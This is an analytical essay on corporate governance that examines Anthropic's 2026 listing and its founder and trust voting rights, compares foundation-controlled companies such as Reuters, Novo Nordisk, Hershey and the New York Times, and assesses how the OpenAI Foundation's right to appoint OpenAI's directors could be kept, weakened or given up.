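| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | 34% above |
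| First close, November 19 | Just over $97 | 17% above |
| Close, December 3 | $121.04 | 46% above |

The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), up from $965 billion in its last private round in May. The first trade briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed up 17%, which is a fairly ordinary first-day gain for an American offering, since banks tend to price new shares a little low. But American share indices hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), so demand was clearly strong.

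Anthropic could probably have sold the shares for more. It and the other sellers sold roughly 980 million shares, so selling at the closing price on the first day of trading would have raised almost $14 billion more. They still priced the shares above the range, so weak voting rights did not force them to accept a price within it.

It is much harder to tell whether buyers applied a smaller discount. Axios had predicted that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to value the stock less, and a high price doesn't refute this, because nobody knows what the same company would have sold for with ordinary voting rights. The 4% discount that Kim and colleagues found outside the United States would have been about $3 a share at Anthropic, or $60 billion in total. The shares fell by more than $14 between the first trade and the first close, so a discount of that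 size could easily have gone unnoticed.

The share price also reflects both control arrangements together, so it doesn't show how much the Trust's appointment right alone affected it. Some buyers may have disliked the Trust but welcomed the founders' majority as a limit on it, and others may have felt the opposite.

### What investors did not win

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to go public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. In September the company asked its existing shareholders to approve giving the founders 50.1% of the votes. That figure appeared in the prospectus on October 26 and still applied when trading began. The Trust kept its four board seats throughout. So the prospect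 of public shareholders led Anthropic to add special rights, and bargaining with buyers does not appear to have removed any.

The existing shareholders had much more at stake than a typical buyer in the offering and could have refused, but they evidently accepted the loss of influence, probably because they expected to make a lot of money from the listing. OpenAI's private investors would face a similar choice if the company proposed to keep the Foundation's right, and the Anthropic precedent suggests that many would accept it.

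Large investors had little bargaining power because Anthropic could have postponed the offering if they had insisted on a sunset clause. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, more than the offering raised. It will need more money eventually, since it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, but it had no urgent need that autumn.

Anthropic also sold to individual investors, who seldom organise around governance. It set aside up to 20% of the shares for them (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), which would be about $16 billion of stock. When investors want more shares than a company is selling, a pension fund that stays away mostly leaves more for other buyers.

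ISS and Glass Lewis could recommend votes against Dario and Daniela Amodei when they stand for re-election, because the structure has no sunset of the kind the advisers look for. Even if every Class A vote went against them, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to re-elect them. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan would not face a public vote, because the Trust elects them.

### Index entry

Their controllers' power has not kept SpaceX or Anthropic out of the Nasdaq-100. SpaceX joined earlier in 2026 under the fast-track rules. As of December 5, Anthropic had not yet joined, but Nasdaq had announced on December 3 that it would do so before trading opens on December 21.

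More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, including $4.5 billion for Invesco QQQ alone. JPMorgan expects them to buy more than $12 billion. Purchases of $6 billion would mean that Anthropic makes up about 0.75% of the index, and purchases of $12 billion would mean about 1.5%. At the December 3 share price, the purchases would equal 5% to 10% of the shares sold in the offering.

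Anthropic was likely to join the Russell 1000 but had not yet done so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Qualify for Russell 1000 After Nov. 19 Debut* (2026) reported that it could join after December 11 if its publicly available shares were worth at least $17.9 billion. The shares sold in the offering were worth more than four times that. If Anthropic joins on schedule, two of the main American index families will have admitted a company whose public shareholders can't decide any board seat.

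Anthropic cannot join the S&P 500 until at least November 2027 because of the 12-month wait. The company also reported an accounting loss of about $80 billion, although its operations brought in cash. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to notes that the company had to revalue as its stock rose. The loss would probably no longer count in S&P's four-quarter profit test by the time Anthropic could join. Neither obstacle is related to the Trust.

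Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares index funds in these listings to force-fed geese, since they must buy the shares regardless of what their managers think of the price. The same objection applies to governance, since savers in these funds will own Anthropic's stock without having accepted its terms. The planned purchases are therefore no evidence that savers approve of the special rights, though they are good evidence that such rights do not block index entry.

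### After the first few weeks

Anthropic's stock has risen 46% in its first two weeks of trading, and shareholders rarely start a governance fight over a stock that is rising that fast. In earlier studies, multi-class companies tended to lose their valuation premium around the seventh year. SpaceX has been public for about six months and Anthropic for about two weeks. Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a public company, and its shareholders have not seen the Trust do anything that cost them money, such as blocking a profitable model.

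Under a typical 180-day lock-up, early investors and employees would be free to sell in mid-May 2027. If they sold heavily and the price fell, funds that bought near the top would have more reason to object to the structure, but Class F holders would still outvote them. The funds' best remaining options would be to sell, sue or try to persuade the founders.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares knew that the founders would win every vote, so the listing did not test an appointment right whose holder could lose a general vote. The OpenAI Foundation would be in that weaker position unless OpenAI added something like Class F before it listed. And with Anthropic already listed, a fund that disliked the Foundation's terms could buy Anthropic shares instead.

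## Listed companies where a foundation or trust holds special rights

A board of trustees has held a protective share in Reuters since 1984, charitable bodies control Novo Nordisk and Hershey, and a family trust controls the New York Times. Outside shareholders did not manage to take these rights away at any of the four long-established companies. But the Reuters trustees agreed to a large exception, and the Hershey trustees tried to sell their control until a state official stopped them. The OpenAI Foundation's appointment right may therefore be at greater risk from the foundation agreeing to weaken it or give it up than from a hostile vote.

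### Reuters: an exception for one family

When the news agency Reuters listed in London in 1984, it issued a single "founders share" to a separate company run by trustees. The share does not let them appoint directors. Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the share gains votes only when a buyer the trustees have not approved acquires 15% of the voting shares or tries to get control of 30%. The trustees then have enough votes to cancel out the buyer's or form a majority themselves. They use this power to protect the Reuters Trust Principles of 1941, the first of which is that Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction".

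In May 2007 the Canadian company Thomson proposed a merger that seemed to break this principle. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the combined business. The offer valued Reuters shares at 43% more than their price before the news, so most shareholders had good reason to accept, but the trustees could have stopped the deal. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson and Reuters in discussions to form global leader* (2007) called the trustees' support a "non-waivable pre-condition".

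Reuters' staff objected more than its investors did. Unions in Britain, Canada and the United States wrote to the trustees to express "deep concern" about a single controlling shareholder, according to the Mail & Guardian. An official of Britain's National Union of Journalists told Press Gazette that the safeguards looked "worthless".

The trustees gave their support about a week after the companies confirmed the talks. They exempted Woodbridge from the 15% limit for as long as the Thomson family controls it (Newswatch's *Reuters agrees to $17.2 billion buyout offer from Thomson* (2007)). In return, the combined company adopted the Trust Principles and the founders share, and Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support them. The merger closed in April 2008.

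The trustees were independent and had a veto, but they allowed a takeover that their first principle was written to prevent. They had no ordinary shares to sell at a premium, so they did not stand to gain directly from the offer price. They may have thought that Reuters needed a bigger partner to compete with Bloomberg, or that a family bound by a written promise was safer than the next bidder.

Thomson Reuters also describes the exception as irrevocable while the Thomson family controls Woodbridge, whose stake has since grown to about 70%. Nobody else can take over the company unless Woodbridge sells, so the 15% limit now matters mainly if it does.

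The founders share has otherwise proved durable. Thomson Reuters caused alarm in 2009 when it gave up its London listing and announced that it would cancel a founders share. The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009) reports that a former editor-in-chief, Michael Reupke, drew attention to the plan. His successor Schlesinger replied in *Thomson Reuters' share structure* that the merged group had consisted of two legal companies with one founders share each, and that one company was disappearing but the share in the other would stay. Under an agreement restated in December 2020, any sale of the Reuters news business to an unrelated buyer now requires the trustees' written consent.

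The trustees are also more independent of the company than the OpenAI Foundation's directors are. A nomination committee selects the trustees, and two of the committee's members are appointed in consultation with the European Court of Human Rights. If OpenAI asked its Foundation for a similar exception, most of the directors deciding would also sit on the company's board.

### Novo Nordisk: a foundation replaces the board

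The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk through an investment company, Novo Holdings. In November 2024 Novo Holdings had 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk. Novo Holdings' unlisted A shares carry ten times as many votes as listed B shares of the same nominal value. The Foundation can decide every shareholder election of directors, so it does not need a special right to appoint them.

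In 2025 Novo lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and by November 10 its shares had fallen 51% since the start of the year. The board wanted to add a few new directors and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted more extensive changes. On October 21 Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two could not agree. Seven of the company's eight shareholder-elected directors, all independent and including the chair, Helge Lund, would leave together.

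The Foundation nominated its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company as well. Sørensen had been Novo's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said that the company's new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, needed a board with new skills and that it was better not to wait for the annual meeting in March. Sørensen would serve for two to three years and find a successor.

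Some outside investors objected, but they held few of the votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Novo's third-largest shareholder, had 1.79% of the shares, or about 0.6% of the votes. It abstained without giving a reason (Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025)). Asianet Newsable reports that the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS opposed the overhaul, and that ISS advised investors to abstain because of "limited transparency and accountability" to minority shareholders. Shareholders elected Sørensen and three other new directors at the meeting on November 14. The Foundation would have won by more than three to one even if every outside shareholder had voted against them.

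After the vote, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* set out a plan to raise the number to at least four at the March 2026 meeting, enough for a majority. The Foundation had already announced in October that it would nominate two more directors in March, so the plan may not have been a concession to the critics. Sørensen promised to talk to minority shareholders and look after the interests of all of them. He won re-election in March.

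Novo's other shareholders own most of the capital but hold 23% of the votes, so they can't remove the extra votes the Foundation has through the A shares. Removing them would require changing the articles of association, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting.

Investors could still respond through the share price, at Novo or elsewhere. Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thinks the affair could damage foreign investors' view of listed companies that Danish foundations own (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, told Kongskov that she would never do what Sørensen did. Neither comment measures what the dispute cost, which would be hard to separate from the effect of Novo's commercial problems.

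Novo's foundation succeeded where OpenAI's nonprofit board had failed in 2023. One important difference is that the foundation backed the chief executive and replaced only directors, so staff had much less reason to revolt. The episode is good evidence that a foundation can overrule outside investors at a listed company, but much weaker evidence on whether it can overrule popular managers.

### Hershey: trustees who wanted to sell

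The trust that controls the chocolate company Hershey exists to support the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for children from poor families. Under a 1909 deed, its duty is to the school, not to Hershey's shareholders (Fortune, 2016). In 2002 the trust held 31% of the common shares and 77% of the votes, so outside shareholders could not outvote it (Convenience Store News, *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*).

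The trust had an endowment of $5.4 billion, more than half of it in Hershey stock, according to Just Food. On July 25, 2002, the trust announced that it was exploring a sale of its controlling interest to meet its duty to diversify and protect its assets (Education Week (2002)). It received two serious bids, one of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and a joint one of about $10.2 billion from Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes.

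Former pupils, residents of the town of Hershey and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed a sale. On August 23 Fisher asked the county court that oversees charitable trusts to block it (GlobeSt (2002)). He argued that a sale would do "irreparable harm" to the town, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. He also planned a law requiring the trustees to consider the community's interests before selling.

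Judge Warren Morgan granted a temporary injunction in September. The trust appealed, and its lawyer argued that Fisher's attempt to control a charitable trust was unprecedented and intruded on the trustees' lawful powers (Fox News). The trust called off the sale that month, before any court held a full hearing on whether the sale could go ahead. It then promised Fisher not to sell control without the county court's approval. In October Morgan dismissed the injunction as moot, but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell (Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*).

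Fisher's motives were probably mixed. He was running for governor, as PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale* notes, and his case was mostly about jobs in the town rather than the children the trust existed to help. An attorney general can evidently keep a charity in control of a company against the charity's wishes. But it is easier for an elected official to defend local jobs than a mission not tied to one place, such as OpenAI's.

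After 2002 the trust used its votes to keep Hershey independent. It blocked a deal with Cadbury in 2007 and stopped Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010. The food company Mondelez made an offer in 2016. The author Joel Glenn Brenner thought investigations and turnover at the trust might weaken its resolve, but this offer failed too. The trust still owned close to a third of Hershey at the time, and according to Fortune, Hershey made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, so its holdings were no more diversified than in 2002.

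### The New York Times: a class that elects most of the board

The New York Times Company's structure comes closest to OpenAI's, because a separate class of shares elects most of its directors. In 2006 Class B shares elected nine of 13 directors and the public's Class A shares elected four. The Sulzberger family owned about 90% of Class B, according to CJR (2006). Class B made up less than 1% of the company's stock, but the family also owned Class A shares. CNN Money (2007) valued the family's whole stake at close to $640 million, somewhat less than a fifth of the company. Lichtenberg counts the Times among the models for Anthropic's share structure, in which the Trust also elects a majority of the board but has no economic stake.

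Hassan Elmasry, who managed a Morgan Stanley fund with 7.6% of the Times's public shares, began a campaign against this structure after the share price had fallen sharply. His options were limited, and he tried most of them:

- In April 2006 his fund and two other large shareholders withheld their votes from the four Class A directors. Reports put the total withheld at 28% or 30%.
- In November he submitted a proposal to put the share structure to a vote and to separate the jobs of chairman and publisher (AP's *Shareholder Steps Up Fight With NY Times* (2006)). The Times left it off the ballot with the SEC's agreement, because only the family could change the structure (The New York Sun's *Times Family Pulls Stake*).
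- In April 2007 shareholders withheld 42% of the votes, according to MediaPost's *Paper Tigers*.

The family moved most of its own assets out of Morgan Stanley, which had managed them for years, and kept the share structure. Some outside investors sided with the family, including Emigrant Bancorp, which held 4.4%. The fund manager Thyra Zerhusen said she had not bought the stock expecting the structure to end (The New York Sun's *N.Y. Times Shareholders Protest Family Control by Withholding Votes*). Morgan Stanley sold its shares later in 2007, after trying for two years to change the structure.

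Two other investment firms, Harbinger and Firebrand, had more success in 2008 with a smaller demand. They bought almost a fifth of the Class A shares and nominated candidates for all four board seats elected by public shareholders. The company avoided a contest by enlarging its board to 15 and giving the firms two seats, but the family still elected the majority. The firms could bargain because public shareholders elected some of the directors, which would not be true at OpenAI if the Foundation appointed every director.

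### What the holders had in common

The table compares the four holders at the time of each dispute.

| Company | Holder's share of the equity | Holder's power | Public official involved | What happened to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 2007–2008 | None | Votes only against an unapproved buyer | None | Bent, with the trustees' consent |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | 28% | 77% of votes | None | Held |
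| Hershey, 2002 | 31% | 77% of votes | State attorney general | Held, against the trustees' wishes |
| New York Times, 2006–2008 | Just under a fifth | Elects nine of 13 directors | None | Held |

In every case, outside shareholders needed the holder's agreement to remove the right. Novo's foundation and Hershey's trust had enough ordinary votes to defeat any proposal. The rights attached to shares held by the Reuters trustees and the Sulzbergers could not be changed without their consent, so these holders did not rely on a majority of all the votes. The OpenAI Foundation will probably have only about a fifth of the general vote, so it would need the kind of legal protection that Reuters and the Times wrote into the terms of their shares.

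A large economic stake does not seem to have been essential. It may have made the holder more credible to other investors, but at Hershey it also gave the trustees their reason to sell. The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed than Hershey's trust was, since nearly all its reported wealth is in OpenAI. However, Hershey's trust could not diversify fully without giving up the votes attached to its shares. The Foundation's appointment right has no known minimum stake, so the Foundation could probably sell much of its stock and still choose the board. Keeping the right separate from the economic stake has this advantage, but it also makes investors uneasy.

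Hershey is the only one of the four where a public official decided the outcome. Fisher, the attorney general, acted to stop the holder from giving up control. Similar intervention could matter to OpenAI, where the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to the 2025 restructuring. However, Fisher could only make the trustees keep their votes, not use them wisely.

### Rights that did not survive

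These four companies are a biased sample. People remember them partly because their special rights lasted, while a company whose trust sold its stake years ago tends to be absorbed by its buyer and forgotten. Suppose that foundations and trusts held protective rights in 40 listed companies in 1985 and later gave them up in 30. A list of today's well-known examples would come mostly from the remaining ten and make the rights look almost permanent.

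In the summer of 2007, the Shorenstein Center's *Press/Politics* named three families who controlled American newspaper companies through two-tiered stock: the Sulzbergers at the New York Times, the Grahams at the Washington Post and the Bancrofts at Dow Jones, which published the Wall Street Journal. The sample is small, but the list was written before anyone knew which families would keep control. Only the Sulzbergers still control their newspaper. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered the Bancrofts about two-thirds more than the market price, and after some resistance, enough of them accepted for the sale to go through that year. The Grahams' company sold the Post to Jeff Bezos in 2013.

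Outside shareholders did not vote the family's rights away in either case. The Bancrofts had enough votes to refuse to sell, but many relatives shared the decision and each would receive cash from a sale. A foundation should be harder to buy out because it has no heirs who want to sell, though it could still sell if it decided that the money would help its mission more than keeping control.

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, owned all of the drug company Wellcome until 1986, then sold shares to the public in stages. In 1995 it agreed to sell its remaining stake of about 40% to Glaxo, which took over the company. The charity controlled Wellcome through ordinary shares, so this is not quite an example of losing a special right. Its reasons for selling resembled those of Hershey's trustees seven years later, but no attorney general blocked the sale.

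## Who could change the OpenAI Foundation's appointment rights after a listing

As far as the public documents show, outside shareholders cannot take away the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's directors unless the Foundation agrees. They could remove some of its appointees, but only by a very large majority. The Foundation could give up the right after notifying two state attorneys general. It could also keep the right but stop using it, which requires no notice.

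### What the Class N shares can do

The appointment right belongs to OpenAI's Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. (Anthropic's Class N is unrelated non-voting stock.) The terms are in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, the charter it filed in Delaware on October 28, 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an October 27 agreement between the state and the Foundation, quotes the main protections.

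While the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states its mission
- complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which usually means a merger or sale that transfers control, or sell material assets
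- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation's rights as the Class N holder

The memorandum sets no expiry date or minimum stake for the appointment right, so the Foundation would keep the right even if it sold all its ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports no known amendment to the charter as of September.

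The Class B exception lets OpenAI authorise more Class B shares, and issue them in acquisitions, without the Foundation's consent. The exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares could never vote on the election of directors. The drafters may have included it only as a precaution, since the memorandum also describes the power to appoint directors as the Foundation's alone. But if Class B shares do carry some vote on directors, OpenAI could increase the number of those votes without the Foundation's consent.

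### How other shareholders can remove directors

Under Delaware's default rule, only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI's charter also allows a two-thirds vote of the stockholders to remove a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

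The Foundation's ordinary shares count in this vote, so the percentage of other shareholders' votes needed for the removal depends on the size of the Foundation's stake. The figures in the table hold if each share has one vote, everyone votes, and the Foundation opposes the removal.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Support needed from all other votes |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 22% | 85% |
| 15% | 78% |
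| 10% | 74% |

If the Foundation held 22%, outside shareholders would need to be about as united as Meta's were on equal voting rights in 2026 to change its appointment rights. They could not succeed if Microsoft, with roughly 23%, sided with the Foundation. Low turnout could also block the change if the charter requires two-thirds of all shares rather than two-thirds of votes cast. If only 85% of the shares not held by the Foundation were voted, even unanimous support among them would fall just short.

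The Foundation would then choose the replacements. The company's board has nine voting members if nobody has left since two bankers joined in July, so shareholders could remove three in a year. The Foundation could then replace them with three people who hold the same views. Unless the charter forbids it, the Foundation might reappoint the directors who were removed.

The removal power could still affect how directors behave. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders would use it against directors who seem too attached to the mission. A director might compromise to avoid a public campaign, even one that would probably fail. The power also becomes more useful to investors as the Foundation's stake shrinks, so the Foundation's control depends somewhat on its stake, although its appointment right doesn't.

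### Whose consent each change needs

The table summarises the other routes under the present terms.

| Change | Who must agree | What outside shareholders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment removing the right | Company's board, stockholders, Foundation | Ask for it, then vote |
| Surrender of the Class N stock | Foundation's board | Ask |
| Sunset agreed before the listing | Company's board, existing stockholders, Foundation | Ask, as prospective buyers |
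| New class that votes for directors | Company's board, stockholders, Foundation | Ask for it, then vote |
| New founder class with general votes only | Company's board, stockholders, possibly the Foundation | Vote, if OpenAI has already listed |
| Merger or sale of the company | Company's board, usually stockholders, Foundation | Vote it down |
| End of California's conditions | Attorney general and Foundation | Ask |

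The Foundation also has an indirect veto over anything the company's board proposes, because it can replace the directors if it dislikes a proposal.

### Changing the charter or the bylaws

In Delaware, the board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so outside shareholders can only ask the board for one. An amendment normally needs a majority of the voting stock. One that would adversely change the powers, preferences or special rights of a class also needs a majority of that class in a separate vote. Because the Foundation owns all of Class N, it could block the removal of its right even if every other shareholder voted in favour.

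The Delaware Supreme Court reads this class-vote rule narrowly. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, it held that the rule protects only rights peculiar to a class, so holders of non-voting shares had no separate vote on a limit on lawsuits against officers. A right to appoint the entire board is clearly peculiar to Class N. But the court held in 1942 that a class doesn't get a separate vote merely because new stock weakens its relative position. The Foundation's written approval right over new stock that can vote on directors therefore protects it where the class-vote rule might not.

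Shareholders have more freedom with bylaws, the company's internal rules, because they can amend them without the board. Delaware allows bylaws to set qualifications for directors. If outside shareholders backed a bylaw barring members of the Foundation's board from also being directors of OpenAI Group, the Foundation's fifth of the votes would not be enough to defeat it, unless the charter required a larger majority.

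The bylaw would probably fail in court, because a bylaw cannot override the charter and this one would sharply restrict the Foundation's choice of directors. The Foundation would also argue that the change needed its written approval. Shareholders could reply that this requirement applies only when the company changes the bylaws, not when shareholders do. Some critics of OpenAI also want the two boards to be separate, which would make the shareholders' position a little awkward for the Foundation's defenders.

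### If the Foundation gives up its right

The California Attorney General's memorandum leaves the decision to relinquish the Class N stock to the Foundation's board. If it did, the Foundation would lose both its appointment right and its six approval rights, which last only as long as it holds the stock. It is less clear what rights a buyer would get, since the memorandum describes these powers only while the Foundation is the holder.

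The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. Surrendering its Class N shares would presumably count as a change of control, though it is not listed separately. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

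Notice is weaker than a veto because if the attorneys general objected and the Foundation went ahead anyway, they would have to go to court. California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the notice period doesn't start until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts. The Foundation's directors also owe their duties to its mission and the public, so they would have to show that the sale served the mission. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped a sale by Hershey's trustees even though they had a respectable reason to sell.

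A smaller concession might not require the 21-day notice. For example, the Foundation could sign a contract with large investors promising to appoint two people they nominate. The charter would stay the same and the Foundation would still control the board, so none of the events on California's list would clearly have occurred. Delaware's condition is worded more broadly and might cover the contract. An informal understanding would be even harder for either state to detect.

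### Changes before the listing

A sunset would have to go into the charter, so it would need the Foundation's approval. It would also require notice to the attorneys general because it would reduce the Class N rights. The banks selling the offering could tell OpenAI that buyers wanted a sunset, but they could not impose one. OpenAI has given no public sign of planning one. If the Foundation agreed to a sunset, exchange rules would make it very difficult to restore the right later.

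Whether OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to create a class of stock for founders or executives depends on what the stock could vote on. The Foundation would have to approve any class that could vote in director elections. OpenAI might not need approval for a class that resembled Anthropic's Class F but carried 50.1% of the general vote and no vote on directors. It could argue that the Foundation still appointed every director and had lost none of its Class N rights.

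Such a share could nevertheless make the Foundation's directors much easier to remove. If the charter counted its votes towards the two-thirds needed for removal, its holder would have 50.1% and need only another 16.6%. With the Foundation owning 22% of the ordinary shares, support from about 43% of the other ordinary votes would be enough, compared with 85% without the new share. The Foundation could reasonably claim that this harmed its rights as the Class N holder and required its approval, but the memorandum's wording doesn't settle the point.

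OpenAI has not announced a founder share class. Exchange rules make one much harder to add after a listing, so executives who want one have a reason to seek it beforehand. OpenAI's directors would have to propose it, and the existing shareholders would then vote on it, as Anthropic's did on a similar proposal. If the Foundation objected, it could replace OpenAI's directors, but its own directors would have to be willing to act.

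### Mergers and takeovers

A merger can rewrite a company's charter without a separate amendment, so it is an obvious way to try to remove special rights. Delaware law does not generally give each class of shares its own vote on a merger. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court refused a class vote to preferred shareholders whose charter protected them against harmful amendments but didn't mention mergers. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court granted a class vote because the charter did mention mergers.

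OpenAI's charter covers changes to the Class N rights "by way of merger or otherwise". The Foundation must also approve any sale of the company that counts as a Deemed Liquidation Event, so outside shareholders have no obvious way to bypass the Foundation's approval through a friendly merger. They could reject a deal that required their vote but could not start one.

A hostile bidder could buy shares directly from other investors without the board's approval. But even if it acquired every share the Foundation didn't own (78% of the ordinary stock), it could not appoint any directors. It could remove a third of the board each year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. Few bidders would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for so little control, so a takeover would probably begin with an offer to the Foundation.

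### The state conditions

The Foundation and California's attorney general can end the memorandum only if both agree in writing. Outside shareholders are not parties to it, but they could lobby the attorney general, who is elected, and a successor might be more willing to relax the conditions. Ending the memorandum would not amend the charter or relieve the Foundation's directors of their duties to its mission.

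The conditions therefore make it hard for the Foundation to give up the right secretly, and the attorneys general can sue if its directors neglect their duties, but the conditions don't require the Foundation to keep Class N forever. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics complained of gaps in the agreement from the start.

### How the right could weaken without changing

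The Foundation's control could weaken even if the charter stayed the same. Not For Private Gain argues that the power to choose directors would be "effectively meaningless" if directors who sat on both boards were loyal mainly to the company. The power would then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

Assuming nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. California requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no Foundation employees who worked on overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company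 was the part that "ensures safety".

The rule for dismissing the chief executive is a more concrete test of the Foundation's power. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, the law professor David Schizer testified in the same lawsuit that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. With eight such directors, that would mean six votes, so any three could keep Sam Altman in the job.

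The Foundation could use its appointment right to get around this, even though the boards overlap. Suppose four of those eight directors want to dismiss Altman, and the two people who serve only on the Foundation's board agree. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, their six votes out of eleven are enough to replace the company directors who disagree, and the new board can then dismiss him. But some of the directors who sit on both boards would have to vote to remove their own colleagues.

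A listing would add financial pressure. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and plans to raise $50 billion by selling new shares, but its share price falls by a fifth after the Foundation delays a model. To raise the same amount, OpenAI would have to issue shares equal to about 6.3% of its existing stock instead of 5%. The Foundation's 22% stake would lose $44 billion on paper. Its directors could accept that loss for the mission, but they would be under great pressure to explain why.

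The Foundation's warrant could also encourage it to favour speed. The warrant requires a tenfold rise in the share price, which implies a company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same as at the restructuring. Not For Private Gain thinks this might bias the Foundation's decisions about releasing models. The effect is hard to predict, because a serious accident could also destroy the warrant's value.

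Employees have a similar interest in the share price. In the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* uses the term "superstakeholders" for people and companies that receive large stakes in an AI company's future profits. It argues that they can push the company away from its mission even when ordinary shareholders have little power. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse a board decision. After a listing, they could see every day how much a delay had cost them, although those who could sell their shares would also depend less on any single decision.

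Investors might also influence who the Foundation appoints. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the bankers who joined in July, have run large companies, which could reassure prospective shareholders. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's website features both of their companies as customers. This doesn't show that OpenAI appointed them to please investors or that they would neglect the mission. But if the Foundation regularly chose people whom investors found reassuring, it could use its right every year and still end up with much the same board shareholders would have elected.

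Formal authority can fail in a dispute, as it did at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the social mission, but in 2022 it sold the brand's Israeli business over that board's objections. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a law paper about OpenAI and Anthropic, takes its title from the company. The comparison is limited because the Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors, whereas Ben & Jerry's independent board could not replace Unilever's.

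### What could keep the right effective

The Foundation can also intervene without replacing anyone. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's power to intervene matters because, according to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or a delegate normally makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

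The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays, caused others by asking for more information, and met no pushback. This is the best public evidence that the Foundation's control is real, but it is limited because OpenAI was private at the time and outsiders don't know how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI lost because of them.

OpenAI's charter also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, and forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests. At a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware, shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit if together they own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million of it, whichever is less. At a $1 trillion company, $2 million is only 0.0002% of the stock. The charter's rule could therefore be valuable after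 a listing, because it would make it hard for shareholders to argue that the directors should have given more weight to profit in a safety decision.

Halting a dangerous model is clearly a matter of "safety and security", but lobbying against an AI law or signing a military contract might not be, and OpenAI hasn't explained where it draws the line. In decisions outside that scope, the directors can weigh shareholders' interests in the usual way, and the Foundation would have to rely mainly on its power to choose directors.

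The Foundation has also become slightly more independent. The attorneys general gave it a year from the restructuring to have a second director who served only on its board, and Paul Christiano's appointment in September met that condition. The Foundation also put him on the safety committee. The other nine directors can outvote these two, but the two can object without having to defend the company's results to its shareholders.

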